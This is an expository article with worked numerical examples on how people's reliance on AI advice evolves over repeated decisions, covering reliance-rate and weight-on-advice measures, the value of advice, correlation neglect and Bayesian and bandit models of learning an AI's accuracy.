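# How reliance on AI advice settles over repeated decisions

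## The repeated decision and what it means for reliance to settle

People who work with an AI adviser usually consult it many times about the same kind of question. A radiologist reads scan after scan with a program that marks suspicious areas, and a loan officer reviews applications that each come with a suggested decision. Each time, the person can follow the advice or overrule it, and may learn something about how good it was. Reliance is the extent to which they follow the advice. Over many decisions, it may rise until the person always follows the advice, fall until they never do, level off somewhere in between, or keep changing.

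Mathematical models of this process predict different long-run outcomes depending on what the person can observe and how they respond to it. There is less laboratory evidence on these outcomes. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should, and found that most measured reliance in each interaction but did little to examine how it develops over time.

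### One round

A doctor sees patients with suspicious lesions and decides for each one whether to take a biopsy, with an AI's recommendation on the screen. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023), a mathematical study of a person who supervises a machine, uses the biopsy decision as its illustration.

When a doctor decides whether to biopsy a lesion, it is already either malignant or benign, but she cannot see which. This fact, which determines the right action, is the task's hidden state. She examines the patient and forms her own judgement, which is what she would do without the AI. The AI then recommends a biopsy or advises against one. If its advice differs from her judgement, she either follows it or overrules it.

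The feedback that follows a decision varies a good deal between settings. If she takes the biopsy, a pathologist examines the tissue and she learns what the lesion was, which is outcome feedback. If she sends the patient home, no tissue is examined and she may never find out. Feedback that arrives only after some choices is called selective feedback, and it makes what she can learn depend on her own choices. Even when results do come back, they can be sparse. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, a study of British family doctors with a cancer risk calculator, points out that these doctors see few patients with possible cancer and so get little feedback about who had it. Finally, the doctor adjusts how inclined she is to follow the AI, by a lot, a little or not at all, and the next patient comes in.

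Experimenters reproduce this loop in simplified form. Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked online workers to judge from a short profile whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each worker did 20 tasks with an AI that was right on 15 of them, and learned the correct answer straight after each decision. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed an experiment with 240 participants. In each round, participants chose whether to use the AI, saw whether it had been right, and then also rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right in future.

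The adjustment at the end of each round links one decision to the next. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) describes repeated use as a chain of human states, where each state is what the person brings to the next episode. It distinguishes this state from the quality of the work done in the episode. A round can go well for the patient without making the doctor more skilled, or it can change how readily she defers to the AI without changing her skill. The simplest models carry forward a single number, either her belief about the AI or her reliance on it.

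### Three things that go by the name "latent"

Papers on this subject use the word "latent" for three different things, and readers who move between them can easily mistake one for another.

One is the hidden state of the task. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) models how an organisation hands decisions to an AI. It uses "latent state" for the conditions under which the organisation has to act, such as the current regime of a financial market, and explicitly excludes the AI's internal state from the term.

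Another is AI quality, the AI's accuracy across tasks, which the doctor also does not know. She learns from the pathologist's report whether this lesion was malignant, but that one result should barely change her estimate of how often the AI is right, because good and poor advisers both get some cases right and some wrong. She also needs to learn how accurate she is herself, since whether to defer depends on that too. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on advice from an opaque algorithm, proposes follow-up studies that would vary the feedback to find out whether participants learn the AI's reliability, their own, or neither.

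The last use of "hidden state" is for a person's trust. Raees and Papangelis treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, since someone may have to rely on a system that they do not much trust. In this use, the state is hidden from the researcher, who sees the person's choices and infers trust from them. Li and colleagues inferred it from the pattern of accepted and rejected recommendations. *When To Seek Help* (2024) checked a similar inference against people's own trust ratings and found that inferred trust and the ratings rose together. Using "hidden state" only for the fact about the single task avoids most of the confusion.

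### Measuring reliance

Suppose the doctor, working alone, makes the right decision in 70% of cases, and the AI's recommendation is right in 80%. Suppose also, to keep the arithmetic simple, that her errors are independent of the AI's. Over 100 patients, the two would compare as follows.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 56 | 14 |
| Doctor wrong | 24 | 6 |

There are only two options, so the doctor and the AI agree when both are right or both are wrong. This happens with 62 patients, and they disagree on the other 38.

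Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance on those 38 cases alone. The reliance rate is the probability that the final choice matches the AI's answer, given that the AI's answer differs from the person's own judgement:

reliance rate = Pr(final choice = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ own judgement).

The condition is needed because reliance can't be measured when the person and the AI agree. If a doctor and an AI both favour a biopsy, the doctor will take the biopsy whether she follows the AI blindly or never looks at its advice. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) withheld advice that matched a participant's first decision, after a pre-study with ten students in which nobody changed a decision that the advice had confirmed.

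Other measures do count the agreements, which makes them hard to compare with the reliance rate. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) used the share of all recommendations that people followed. On this measure, the doctor who never looks at the screen scores 62%, and one who gives way in half of her disagreements scores 81%. Their reliance rates are 0% and 50%. The reliance rate is harder to measure, however, because researchers must record the person's own judgement before the advice appears. Of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 used a procedure of this kind. Li and colleagues showed the recommendation together with the task, so some of the acceptances in their data must be cases where people would have chosen the same answer anyway.

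For numerical estimates the usual measure is the weight on advice. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, give it as

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If the doctor puts the risk of cancer at 10%, the AI puts it at 30% and she revises to 20%, she has moved halfway to the AI's estimate, so the weight she gave the advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it fully. In one experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 people guessed how heavy a stranger was from a photograph and then received the same advice, 163 pounds, under different labels. They gave the advice an average weight of 0.45 when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labeled as coming from other people.

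The measure fails when the advice equals the first estimate, for much the same reason that agreement is uninformative in a yes-or-no choice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' software, notes that the formula then divides by zero. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) adds that the measure is unstable when the two are close, and that it can fall below zero or rise above one. A doctor who starts at 29%, hears 30% and ends at 31% has a weight of 2, though she has hardly moved. A mean weight of 0.5 is also ambiguous, since it can come from people who all move halfway to the advice or from a group in which half adopt it and half ignore it.

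Over-reliance means following the AI more than would give the best expected result with the information available, and under-reliance means following it less. Guo and colleagues compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case, the person's own judgement and the AI's recommendation, and makes the best possible use of all three.

Many experimenters apply a cruder test and count every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance and every rejection of right advice as under-reliance. The running example shows the trouble with it. Suppose the doctor has no means of telling good advice from bad in the particular case, and follows the AI in a fraction r of disagreements. Out of 100 decisions she then gets

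56 + 24r + 14(1 − r) = 70 + 10r

right. This is highest at r = 1, where she matches the AI's 80. Yet she has now accepted wrong advice 20 times, and the cruder test marks her down as over-relying, when any other policy open to her would do worse.

If the doctor has some sense of when the AI is wrong, the best reliance rate drops below 100% and her accuracy can exceed 80%. With perfect discernment, she would follow the AI in exactly the 24 disagreements where it is right, a reliance rate of 63%, and decide correctly in 94 cases. If she followed it equally often but in the worst possible choice of cases, she would decide correctly in only 66. Because the rate alone does not determine the quality of her decisions, Guo and colleagues separate the loss caused by following too much or too little from the loss caused by following in the wrong cases. Whether a recommendation is worth following at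 all depends on how it relates to the hidden state.

### What it means to settle

The reliance rate is a disposition, namely how likely the doctor would be at a given moment to give way if a disagreement with the AI came up. The rate converges if it approaches a limit as decisions accumulate, which means that for any margin, however narrow, it eventually stays within that margin of the limit. Someone who walks towards a wall and covers half the remaining distance with each step converges on the wall in this sense.

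A stable level is one to which reliance returns after a small disturbance, as a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl. We can find such levels using drift, the average change in reliance per decision. At a stable level the drift is zero, with upward drift just below and downward drift just above. Zero drift alone doesn't make a level stable, because the drift on either side may carry reliance further away. Reliance also may not converge to a stable level. Even a good AI makes more errors in some weeks than in others by chance, so unless the doctor's adjustments shrink with experience, her reliance may keep fluctuating around that level indefinitely.

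A level of reliance is absorbing if the process cannot leave it after reaching it. If the doctor switches the recommendations off for good, she sees no more advice, so she cannot change her mind by seeing the AI get cases right.

When reliance has several stable levels, each has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which reliance settles at that level. Starting points that are close together can still lead to different levels if they lie in different basins. Two doctors with the same AI and the same kind of patients might therefore end up relying on it to very different degrees because one began hopeful and the other sceptical.

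These terms apply to beliefs as well as behaviour, and the two need not settle together. De Véricourt and Gurkan track the probability b that the supervisor assigns to the machine being the better judge, using its log-odds, log(b/(1 − b)), which grow without limit as b approaches 1 and fall without limit as b approaches 0. A belief can keep changing after behaviour has settled. If the doctor defers whenever she thinks the AI is more accurate than her own 70%, her choices stay the same while her estimate of its accuracy drifts between 75% and 90%. But a doctor who believes that she and the AI are about equally good may switch back and forth with tiny changes of opinion. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026), a study of drivers who repeatedly meet a robot car, models this difference with a short-term strategy that changes fast and a belief about the robot that changes slowly.

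Unchanged answers are weak evidence that a belief has settled. In the data that Biswas and colleagues reanalysed, stated beliefs did not change at all from one trial to the next 67.3% of the time. Some participants may have stopped learning. Others may have shifted by too little to bother moving the slider, or rounded to a familiar number. The reports would look the same in all three cases.

Reliance can also settle at the wrong level. If a doctor sees the AI fail on her first few patients and permanently stops relying on it, her reliance has settled, but she is 70% accurate when she could have been 80% accurate. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* identifies conditions under which the supervisor may make the opposite mistake and come to believe that the machine is the better judge when it isn't.

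Reliance can develop in four ways over repeated decisions. It may become complete, in which case the doctor in the running example is right 80% of the time, like the AI. It may fall to zero, leaving her with her own 70%. It may settle at an intermediate level, where she is right 75% of the time if she blindly follows the AI in half of their disagreements, and more often if she chooses well when to follow it. Or it may never settle, as with the supervisor in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model who "never fully ignores but regularly overrules" the machine. An intermediate average across a group is poor evidence that individuals settle at an intermediate level, because a group in which half always follow the AI and half never do has the same average. Laboratory sessions also usually include only ten or twenty decisions, which makes it hard to tell whether reliance has settled or is still changing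 slowly.

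## How the hidden state makes advice worth following

How much a doctor should rely on an AI depends on what its recommendation adds to her knowledge of the hidden state. We can work out the best level of reliance by assuming she already knows how accurate she and the AI are. In practice, she would have to learn both accuracies from experience, or adjust her reliance after each outcome until it came close to the best level.

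If she could see whether the lesion was malignant, she would choose the right action whatever the AI recommended, so the recommendation would be worth nothing to her. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, note in passing that AI predictions would be redundant if the truth were available at the time of the decision.

Advice is also worthless if it doesn't vary with the hidden state. By Bayes' rule, a recommendation to take a biopsy changes the odds of malignancy as follows:

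odds after = odds before × Pr(AI recommends biopsy | malignant) / Pr(AI recommends biopsy | benign).

If the AI recommends a biopsy for 30% of malignant lesions and 30% of benign ones, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Such an AI can still be very accurate. If only 5% of lesions are malignant, a program that never recommends a biopsy is right 95% of the time, even though the doctor learns nothing from it.

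### What the AI adds to own judgement

Advice can vary with the hidden state and still add nothing to what the doctor knows. A program that always made the same decisions as she does would be right in 70% of cases, as she is, but it would never give her a reason to change her mind. Advice is informative only if it changes the probabilities of the hidden state after her own judgement has been taken into account.

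Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, a purely theoretical paper, turn this idea into a measure. They define the value of a piece of information, v, as the amount by which it would lower the expected loss of someone who made the best possible use of it. If H is what the person already knows and A is the AI's advice, the advice is worth

v(A | H) = v(H, A) − v(H).

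They call this the marginal value of the AI's information. It can't be negative, because an ideal decision-maker could always ignore the advice.

In the running example, the doctor is right in 70% of cases and the AI in 80%. Suppose that half of the lesions are malignant and that she and the AI each err equally often on malignant and benign ones. Guessing would produce 50 errors in 100 cases and the AI alone makes 20, so its advice would prevent 30 errors for someone who could only guess. It prevents only 10 for the doctor, because she makes 30 errors on her own and can do no better than 20 with both sources. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) defines a closely related measure and also applies it in the other direction, to measure what human decisions add to AI predictions. In this example, the doctor's decisions add nothing, since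 she does best by always following the AI.

Informative advice has no value if it never changes a decision. Suppose the AI were right only 60% of the time. When it disagreed with the doctor, the probability that she was right would fall from 70% to 61%, and when it agreed with her, the probability would rise to 78%. Her confidence would change, but she would still follow her own judgement every time.

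The opposite can happen too, as Amin and colleagues show with a disease that affects one person in a thousand. The doctor and the AI each detect 70% of the people who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who don't. Because healthy people far outnumber sick ones, a single flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%. If both flag the same patient on independent evidence, the probability is 83.1%. A doctor who treats only when disease is more likely than not would never act on either source alone, but she would act on the two together. If the AI instead reads an X-ray the doctor has already read, it may help a novice a lot but an expert hardly at all. Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of marginal value to stand-alone value can be anything from zero upwards, so the AI that scores best when tested alone may not be the one that helps a given doctor most.

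### Accepting or rejecting a recommendation

In the running example, the AI is right and the doctor wrong in 24% of all cases, and the reverse holds in 14%. Given a disagreement, the probability that the AI is right is therefore

0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) ≈ 63%.

If every disagreement looks the same to her, always following the AI would give her 80 correct decisions in 100. Following it in only 63% of disagreements, to match its chance of being right when they disagree, would give her about 76.

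When tasks are identical, each percentage point of reliance changes accuracy by the same amount. The best reliance rate is therefore 100% if the AI is more accurate than the doctor and 0% if it is less accurate. If they are equally accurate, every rate does equally well.

This conclusion doesn't require independent errors. Suppose the doctor and the AI tend to misjudge the same lesions, and both are wrong in 15 cases out of 100 instead of 6. Then only the AI is right in 15 cases, and only the doctor is right in 5. They disagree less often, and the AI is right in 75% of the disagreements, but always following it still gains her 10 correct decisions. Cases in which both are right or both are wrong don't affect this gain, so it equals the difference between the two accuracies.

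It does require both kinds of error to be equally bad. Suppose missing a cancer is three times as bad as taking an unnecessary biopsy, so a biopsy is worthwhile whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 25%. With half of the lesions malignant, as before, that probability is 63% when only the AI favours a biopsy and 37% when only the doctor does. She should take the biopsy in both situations, following the AI when it recommends one and overruling it when it advises against one, so her best reliance rate is 50%.

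### Easy and hard tasks

An intermediate rate can also be best when the AI is better at some tasks than at others. Suppose the AI is right on 95% of easy tasks and 55% of hard ones, while the doctor is right on 75% of both. Easy tasks make up 60% of the total, and within each type the AI's errors are independent of the doctor's. Over 2,000 tasks, they would be expected to disagree as follows.

| | 1,200 easy tasks | 800 hard tasks |
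|---|---|---|
| AI right, doctor wrong | 285 | 110 |
| Doctor right, AI wrong | 45 | 270 |

Working alone, the doctor would get 1,500 tasks right. If she can tell easy tasks from hard ones, she should follow the AI on the easy ones, where it is right in 86% of the disagreements, and overrule it on the hard ones, where it is right in 29%. She would then get 1,740 tasks right, or 87%. She follows the AI in 330 of the 710 disagreements, a reliance rate of about 46%.

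If she can't tell the two types apart, all 710 disagreements look alike to her, and the AI is right in 395 of them, or 56%. Her best policy is then full reliance, which gives 79% accuracy. If she instead kept her reliance rate at 46% but chose the cases at random, her accuracy would be about 77%, ten points lower than with good sorting at the same rate.

The doctor may sort tasks imperfectly. If she classifies each task correctly with probability q, and follows the AI only on those that seem easy to her, her accuracy is 67 + 20q percent. This exceeds 79%, her accuracy if she always follows the AI, only if q is above 0.6. A doctor with a weaker sense of when the AI fails would do better to follow it on every task.

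*Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022), a theoretical study of when a person and an algorithm together can outperform either alone, treats choosing the better of the two for each type of case as the ideal rule, but says people are unlikely to combine advice so well. Guo and colleagues measure how far short they fall. Their baseline is always or never following the AI, whichever does better (79% in this example), and their benchmark is the best case-by-case choice (87%). They applied this method to published experiments. In one by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and the AI was so consistently better than they were that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by consulting them. In one by Bansal and colleagues, on law-school admission questions, the AI was about as accurate as the participants, and the gap between baseline and benchmark was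 large. Participants followed the AI too often, but this reduced their performance much less than following it on the wrong questions did.

### How far to move a numerical estimate

If the doctor has to estimate a quantity, such as the thickness of a lesion, she can move part of the way towards the AI's figure. Suppose that neither she nor the AI is too high or too low on average. Let σ_H² be the variance of her errors, σ_A² the variance of the AI's errors, and c the covariance between them, which is positive if they tend to err in the same direction. With a weight w on the advice, her final error is (1 − w) times her own error plus w times the AI's, and its variance is

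V(w) = (1 − w)²σ_H² + w²σ_A² + 2w(1 − w)c.

The best weight is the one at which a small change in w no longer alters V. Setting the derivative to zero gives

w* = (σ_H² − c) / (σ_H² + σ_A² − 2c).

The numerator is her error variance minus the covariance, and the denominator is the variance of the difference between the two estimates.

If her error variance is 4, the AI's is 1 and their errors are independent, the best weight on the AI's estimate is 4/5 = 0.8. The variance of her final error is then 0.8, lower than the AI's own 1, because the errors partly cancel when she averages the estimates. So even with identical tasks, the best weight is below 1. For a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to do a biopsy, the best reliance rate was 0 or 1 because she can't average the two options.

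The formula for V also gives the cost of using the wrong weight:

V(w) = V(w*) + (w − w*)² × variance of the difference.

A doctor who moved halfway to the AI's figure would have an error variance of 1.25. That is much lower than 4, but copying the AI's figure would have been better still. In this example, she beats the AI only if she gives its advice a weight between 0.6 and 1. A weight of 0.45, the average that Logg and colleagues found for advice labelled as coming from an algorithm, would give a variance of 1.41.

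Correlated errors change both the best weight and how much she can gain from it. The results below use the same variances of 4 and 1.

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on advice | Error variance at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.88 |

At a correlation of 0.5, her error amounts to the AI's error plus some noise of her own, so her estimate adds nothing and she should adopt the AI's. Above 0.5, the best weight on the AI's estimate exceeds 1, which means moving past it, because her errors tend to be exaggerated versions of the AI's. If her figure is higher than the AI's, both are probably too high, and the truth is probably below the AI's figure. Moving past the AI's estimate is risky if she is unsure of the correlation. With a weight of 1.25 and independent errors, her error variance would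 be 1.81, whereas copying the AI gives a variance of 1 whatever the correlation is.

The best weight also varies from case to case if she sometimes knows something the AI doesn't. Suppose that for some patients a physical examination cuts her error variance from 4 to 0.25. With independent errors, the best weight for those patients is 0.2, and remains 0.8 for the others. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, a study in *Management Science*, hypothesizes that people tend to use one constant weight in both situations. Any constant weight would be too high for some of her patients, too low for others, or both.

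### Evidence counted twice

The person's errors and the AI's are often correlated because both draw on the same evidence. Amin and colleagues model this with a large pool of equally informative clues about an unknown quantity. The person and the AI each see some of the clues and average them. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person also sees. If the AI sees ten clues and the person sees six of them, λ is 0.6.

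An ideal decision-maker separates the clues that the AI's advice adds from those she already has. The advice is worth more to her if the AI is more capable, and less if their clues overlap more or she is more expert herself. A decision-maker with "correlation neglect" treats the AI's estimate as if it rested on entirely separate evidence. She therefore counts the shared clues twice, and gives them too much weight compared with her other clues and with what is typical for such cases.

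There is some evidence that professionals make this mistake. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) reproduces the abstract of a study of radiologists by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz. They found that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and did not account for the correlation between the two. They concluded that, unless these mistakes could be corrected, it would be best to assign most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

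For squared error and some similar measures of loss, Amin and colleagues prove that

gain from having the AI = v(A | H) − penalty for misuse,

where the penalty is the average distance, measured by the same loss, between the person's decision and the ideal one. The doctor who moves halfway in the independent-errors example illustrates the result. Ideal use would cut her error variance from 4 to 0.8, a marginal value of 3.2. She loses 0.45 through the wrong weight, so her actual gain is 2.75. Nothing prevents the penalty from exceeding the marginal value, and in that case she would do better without the AI.

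To find out when correlation neglect does this much damage, the authors measure information by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H that of the person's clues and τ_A that of the AI's, and let T be their sum. The neglectful person believes that her expected squared error is 1/T. It is really

1/T + 2λτ_A/T².

Any AI helps her if less than half of its evidence overlaps with hers. If more than half does, the AI helps only when τ_A is above (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1), and a weaker one makes her worse.

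When τ₀ = τ_H = 1 and the overlap is 0.6, a person working alone has an expected squared error of 0.5. Advice from an AI with a precision of 0.2 raises this to 0.504. The advice helps her once the AI's precision passes 0.4, but above about 1.21 the AI alone would do better than the pair. If the overlap exceeds 0.75, the pair can't do better than both the person alone and the AI alone, whatever the AI's precision.

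The paper concludes that as AI improves, automation will eventually outperform people who use AI advice, provided that they go on using it in the same way. The conclusion depends heavily on that condition, since an ideal decision-maker in the model never does worse than the AI alone. The paper leaves to future work a model in which people gradually learn from repeated use how far the AI's evidence overlaps with their own. It also argues that this overlap stays roughly constant as AIs improve, because an AI that samples more clues from the same pool picks up new and familiar ones in fixed proportions, but it acknowledges that new sensors or a change in what people pay attention to would alter the overlap.

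### Estimates from people using two chatbots

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to yes-or-no decisions and fits it to data. In this version, a worker expresses her evidence and the AI's as log-odds, which are positive if the evidence favours "yes" and further from zero if it is stronger. She takes a weighted sum of the two and answers "yes" if it is positive. She can therefore overrule weak advice when her own evidence is strong, so her best reliance rate may be intermediate.

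Two characteristics of the worker, awareness and trust, determine the weights. Awareness runs from 0, if she ignores the overlap, to 1, if she allows for it correctly. Trust multiplies the weight she gives the AI's evidence, so 1 leaves that weight unchanged and 0.5 halves it.

For a worker with no awareness, the AI can do harm only if the overlap is greater than 1 minus half her trust. That threshold is 0.5 with full trust and 0.75 with half trust (0.5). At an overlap of 0.9, the AI must reach 80% of the worker's own capability before it helps her if she has full trust, but only 60% if she has half trust. Lower trust helps her here because it reduces the evidence she counts twice. When the AI is strong, lower trust is a disadvantage. At an overlap of 0.5, a worker with full trust outperforms the AI until its capability is 1.62 times her own, while one with half trust falls behind at 1.41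 times. The best level of trust may therefore differ between someone who makes one mistake and someone who makes none.

The data come from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. They first answered alone and stated their confidence, then consulted either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b and answered again. Kong and colleagues used 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers in which the AI chose a single option. Workers' accuracy rose from 61.2% alone to 82.4% after consulting the AI. Workers with GPT-4o reached 85.1%, below the 88.4% that GPT-4o scored alone. Workers with Llama reached 79.5%, compared with 78.7% for Llama alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

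The estimated overlap was small, at 0.071 for GPT-4o and 0.127 for Llama. It was about 0.20 in mathematics and close to zero in moral reasoning. Estimated trust was 0.285, which suggests that workers gave the AI's evidence little more than a quarter of the weight it deserved. They still followed GPT-4o in 70% of their disagreements with it, because the AI's evidence was often far stronger than theirs. On a question that the AI answered correctly in every test run, its log-odds were set at about 5.3. Multiplying this by 0.285 gives 1.5, which is still higher than the log-odds of 1.3 for a worker who said she was very confident.

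To estimate how much workers could have gained from better reliance, Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that settled each disagreement by choosing whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's record on that question. The rule followed GPT-4o in about 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, to 87.7%. With Llama, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the workers' ability to read Llama's answer and judge its reasoning, which the rule could not take into account.

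Some of what the trust estimate counts as distrust may be ignorance of how reliable the AI was on a given question. The AI's record was its success rate over up to 50 attempts at the question, but the workers saw only the conversation in front of them. The estimate of awareness is also uncertain. One estimation method put it at 0.315 and another at 1, although the paper does reject complete neglect of the overlap. The overlap was so small that the experiment was a weak test of whether people count shared evidence twice.

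## Learning the AI's quality by trying it

A doctor who starts using a new AI doesn't know how accurate it is and has to find out from experience. Suppose the AI's accuracy is fixed, she knows she is right in 70% of cases, and all cases look alike to her. She should then follow the AI whenever she expects it to be right more than 70% of the time. If she revises that expectation by Bayes' rule, whether she ends up relying on whichever of them is more accurate depends on which outcomes she sees.

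### When she sees every outcome

In the easier situation, the doctor sees the AI's recommendation in every case and later learns the truth, whether or not she followed the advice. In this simplified example, she believes the AI is right either 80% or 60% of the time, and at first considers these equally likely.

By Bayes' rule, a correct recommendation multiplies the odds that she has the better AI by 0.8/0.6, or 1.33. A wrong one multiplies them by 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying becomes adding, so the log of the odds is a running total that rises by 0.288 with each correct recommendation and falls by 0.693 with each error. Statisticians call this total the log-likelihood ratio. If the AI really is right 80% of the time, the total changes on average by

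0.8 × 0.288 − 0.2 × 0.693 ≈ 0.09

per outcome. If the AI is right only 60% of the time, the average change is about −0.10. The drift is towards the truth in both cases.

The same holds for any two accuracies. If the true accuracy is p and the alternative is q, the average change in favour of the truth is

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is positive whenever p and q differ. To see why, take the factor by which each outcome multiplies the odds on the false possibility. When the 80% AI is the true one, this factor is 0.75 after a correct recommendation and 2 after an error, and its average is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 2 = 1. But the logarithm rises more and more slowly, so it gives large factors less credit than small ones lose. A factor that varies around an average of 1 therefore has an average logarithm below zero, and the false possibility loses ground.

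The total must reach log 19, or 2.94, for odds of 19 to 1 (a probability of 95%). At 0.0915 per outcome this takes about 32 outcomes, though chance can easily delay it. The total still has a 9% probability of favouring the worse AI after 32 outcomes, and about 1% after 100. Similar accuracies take much longer to tell apart. If the alternatives were 80% and 75%, the drift would be only 0.007 and she would need about 420 outcomes, more than a family doctor with few possible cancer patients is likely to collect.

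Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) prove a general version of this result in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*. They study a seller who doesn't know which of two demand curves describes the customers. The mathematics is the same because each sales attempt succeeds or fails with a probability that depends on which curve is true. If the two probabilities always differ by more than a fixed amount δ, the drift is at least 2δ² and the expected probability of the false hypothesis shrinks exponentially. For a gap of 0.2, the bound is 0.08, slightly below the 0.09 in the example.

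Her behaviour settles as well. She follows the AI when the total is above zero, and a total that drifts steadily away from zero crosses it only a limited number of times. Her reliance therefore ends at 100% if the AI is more accurate than she is and at 0% if it is less accurate. The exception is an AI exactly as accurate as she is. If she considered every possible accuracy, her estimate of the AI's accuracy would close in on 70% but keep crossing it, so she would keep switching between the AI's advice and her own judgement forever. Her patients would be no worse off.

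All this assumes that the truth is among the possibilities she considers. If the AI were right 72% of the time, the total would still rise by 0.013 per outcome on average, and she would slowly become certain that its accuracy was 80%. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, study such mistakes when a person's actions also affect what she observes. Roughly, they find that she can settle on an action only if it is best under the possibility that most closely fits the data it produces. Several actions may meet this condition, and her initial beliefs can determine which one she settles on.

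### When she learns only by using it

Now suppose that the AI is a separate program. The doctor either gives it a case and adopts its answer, or decides alone and never finds out what it would have recommended. She knows that her own judgement is right 70% of the time, but not how often the program is right. Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler who chooses between slot machines ("one-armed bandits") and learns only about the one he plays.

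A Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe her belief. Beta(8,2) is the belief of someone who has in effect already seen the AI get eight cases right and two wrong, so she expects it to be right 8/10, or 80%, of the time. After s more correct answers and f more errors, she expects

(8 + s) / (10 + s + f).

If the AI fails on the first case, her estimate drops to 8/11, or 73%, and she uses it again. If it fails on the second case too, the estimate drops to 8/12, or 67%. A short-sighted doctor, who thinks only of the case in front of her, then goes back to her own judgement. She learns nothing about the AI by deciding alone, so her estimate stays at 67% for every later patient. Zero reliance is absorbing because the only evidence that could change her mind comes from using the AI.

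An AI that is right 80% of the time has a 4% chance of failing on both of the first two cases. Other sequences also push her estimate below 70%. For example, one correct answer and two errors leave it at 9/13, or 69%. The probability that she eventually abandons the AI is the total probability of all sequences that push her estimate below 70% at some point.

| AI's true accuracy | Probability that she gives it up for good |
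|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 75% | 52% |
| 70% or less | 100% |

So even if her initial estimate of 80% is exactly right, she has about a one in four chance of abandoning an AI that would have served her better than her own judgement.

She tends to correct an overestimate of the AI's accuracy, because thinking highly of the AI leads her to use it and see its errors. If the AI is right 60% of the time, she gives it up after about 13 cases on average. She also eventually stops using an AI exactly as accurate as she is, although with full feedback she would have kept switching to and from it forever.

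A doctor may also never try the AI. If she holds a Beta(2,1) belief about its accuracy, she expects it to be right 67% of the time. This is below her own accuracy, so she won't use it if she considers only the current case. Yet under the same belief, there is a 51% probability that the AI is more accurate than she is. Her decision depends on her average estimate, and the possibility that the AI is very poor lowers that average.

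### What another trial is worth

The short-sighted doctor overlooks that a trial also helps with later cases. Suppose that after two failures she plans to use the AI once more and, if it is right, a second time. If it is right both times, her estimate rises to 10/14, or 71%, and she keeps using it. Otherwise she gives it up.

The first trial lowers her chance of a correct decision from 70% to 67%. She carries out the second trial only if the first succeeds, and it lowers her chance by less than one percentage point. Together, the trials reduce her correct decisions by 0.038 on average. If the AI is right both times, which has a probability of 8/12 × 9/13, or 46%, she gains 1.4 percentage points on every later case. The expected gain is 0.0066 correct decisions per later case, which outweighs the loss if at least six cases remain after the two trials, so a doctor who expects hundreds more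 patients should not give up after two failures.

More patience makes a mistaken rejection less likely, but one can still happen as long as she gives later cases less weight than sooner ones. Suppose each case counts 95% as much as the one before it, so that all future cases together count as much as 19 present ones. If the AI fails on the first five cases, her belief is Beta(8,7) and her estimate of its accuracy is 53%. She would lose 0.167 correct decisions on average by trying it once more. She gives only about a 9% probability to its accuracy being above 70%, so even if that one trial revealed the exact figure, which is a generous assumption, she would gain only about 0.0046 correct decisions per later case. Multiplied by 19, that gain is 0.088, which is less than she would lose on the trial. She should therefore stop using the AI, and she will then learn nothing more about its accuracy.

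A user who gives up after five failures in a row at the start will mistakenly reject an AI that is right 80% of the time at least once in 3,125 times. A more patient user would tolerate more failures, but at any fixed discount rate, a long enough run of failures makes stopping the best choice.

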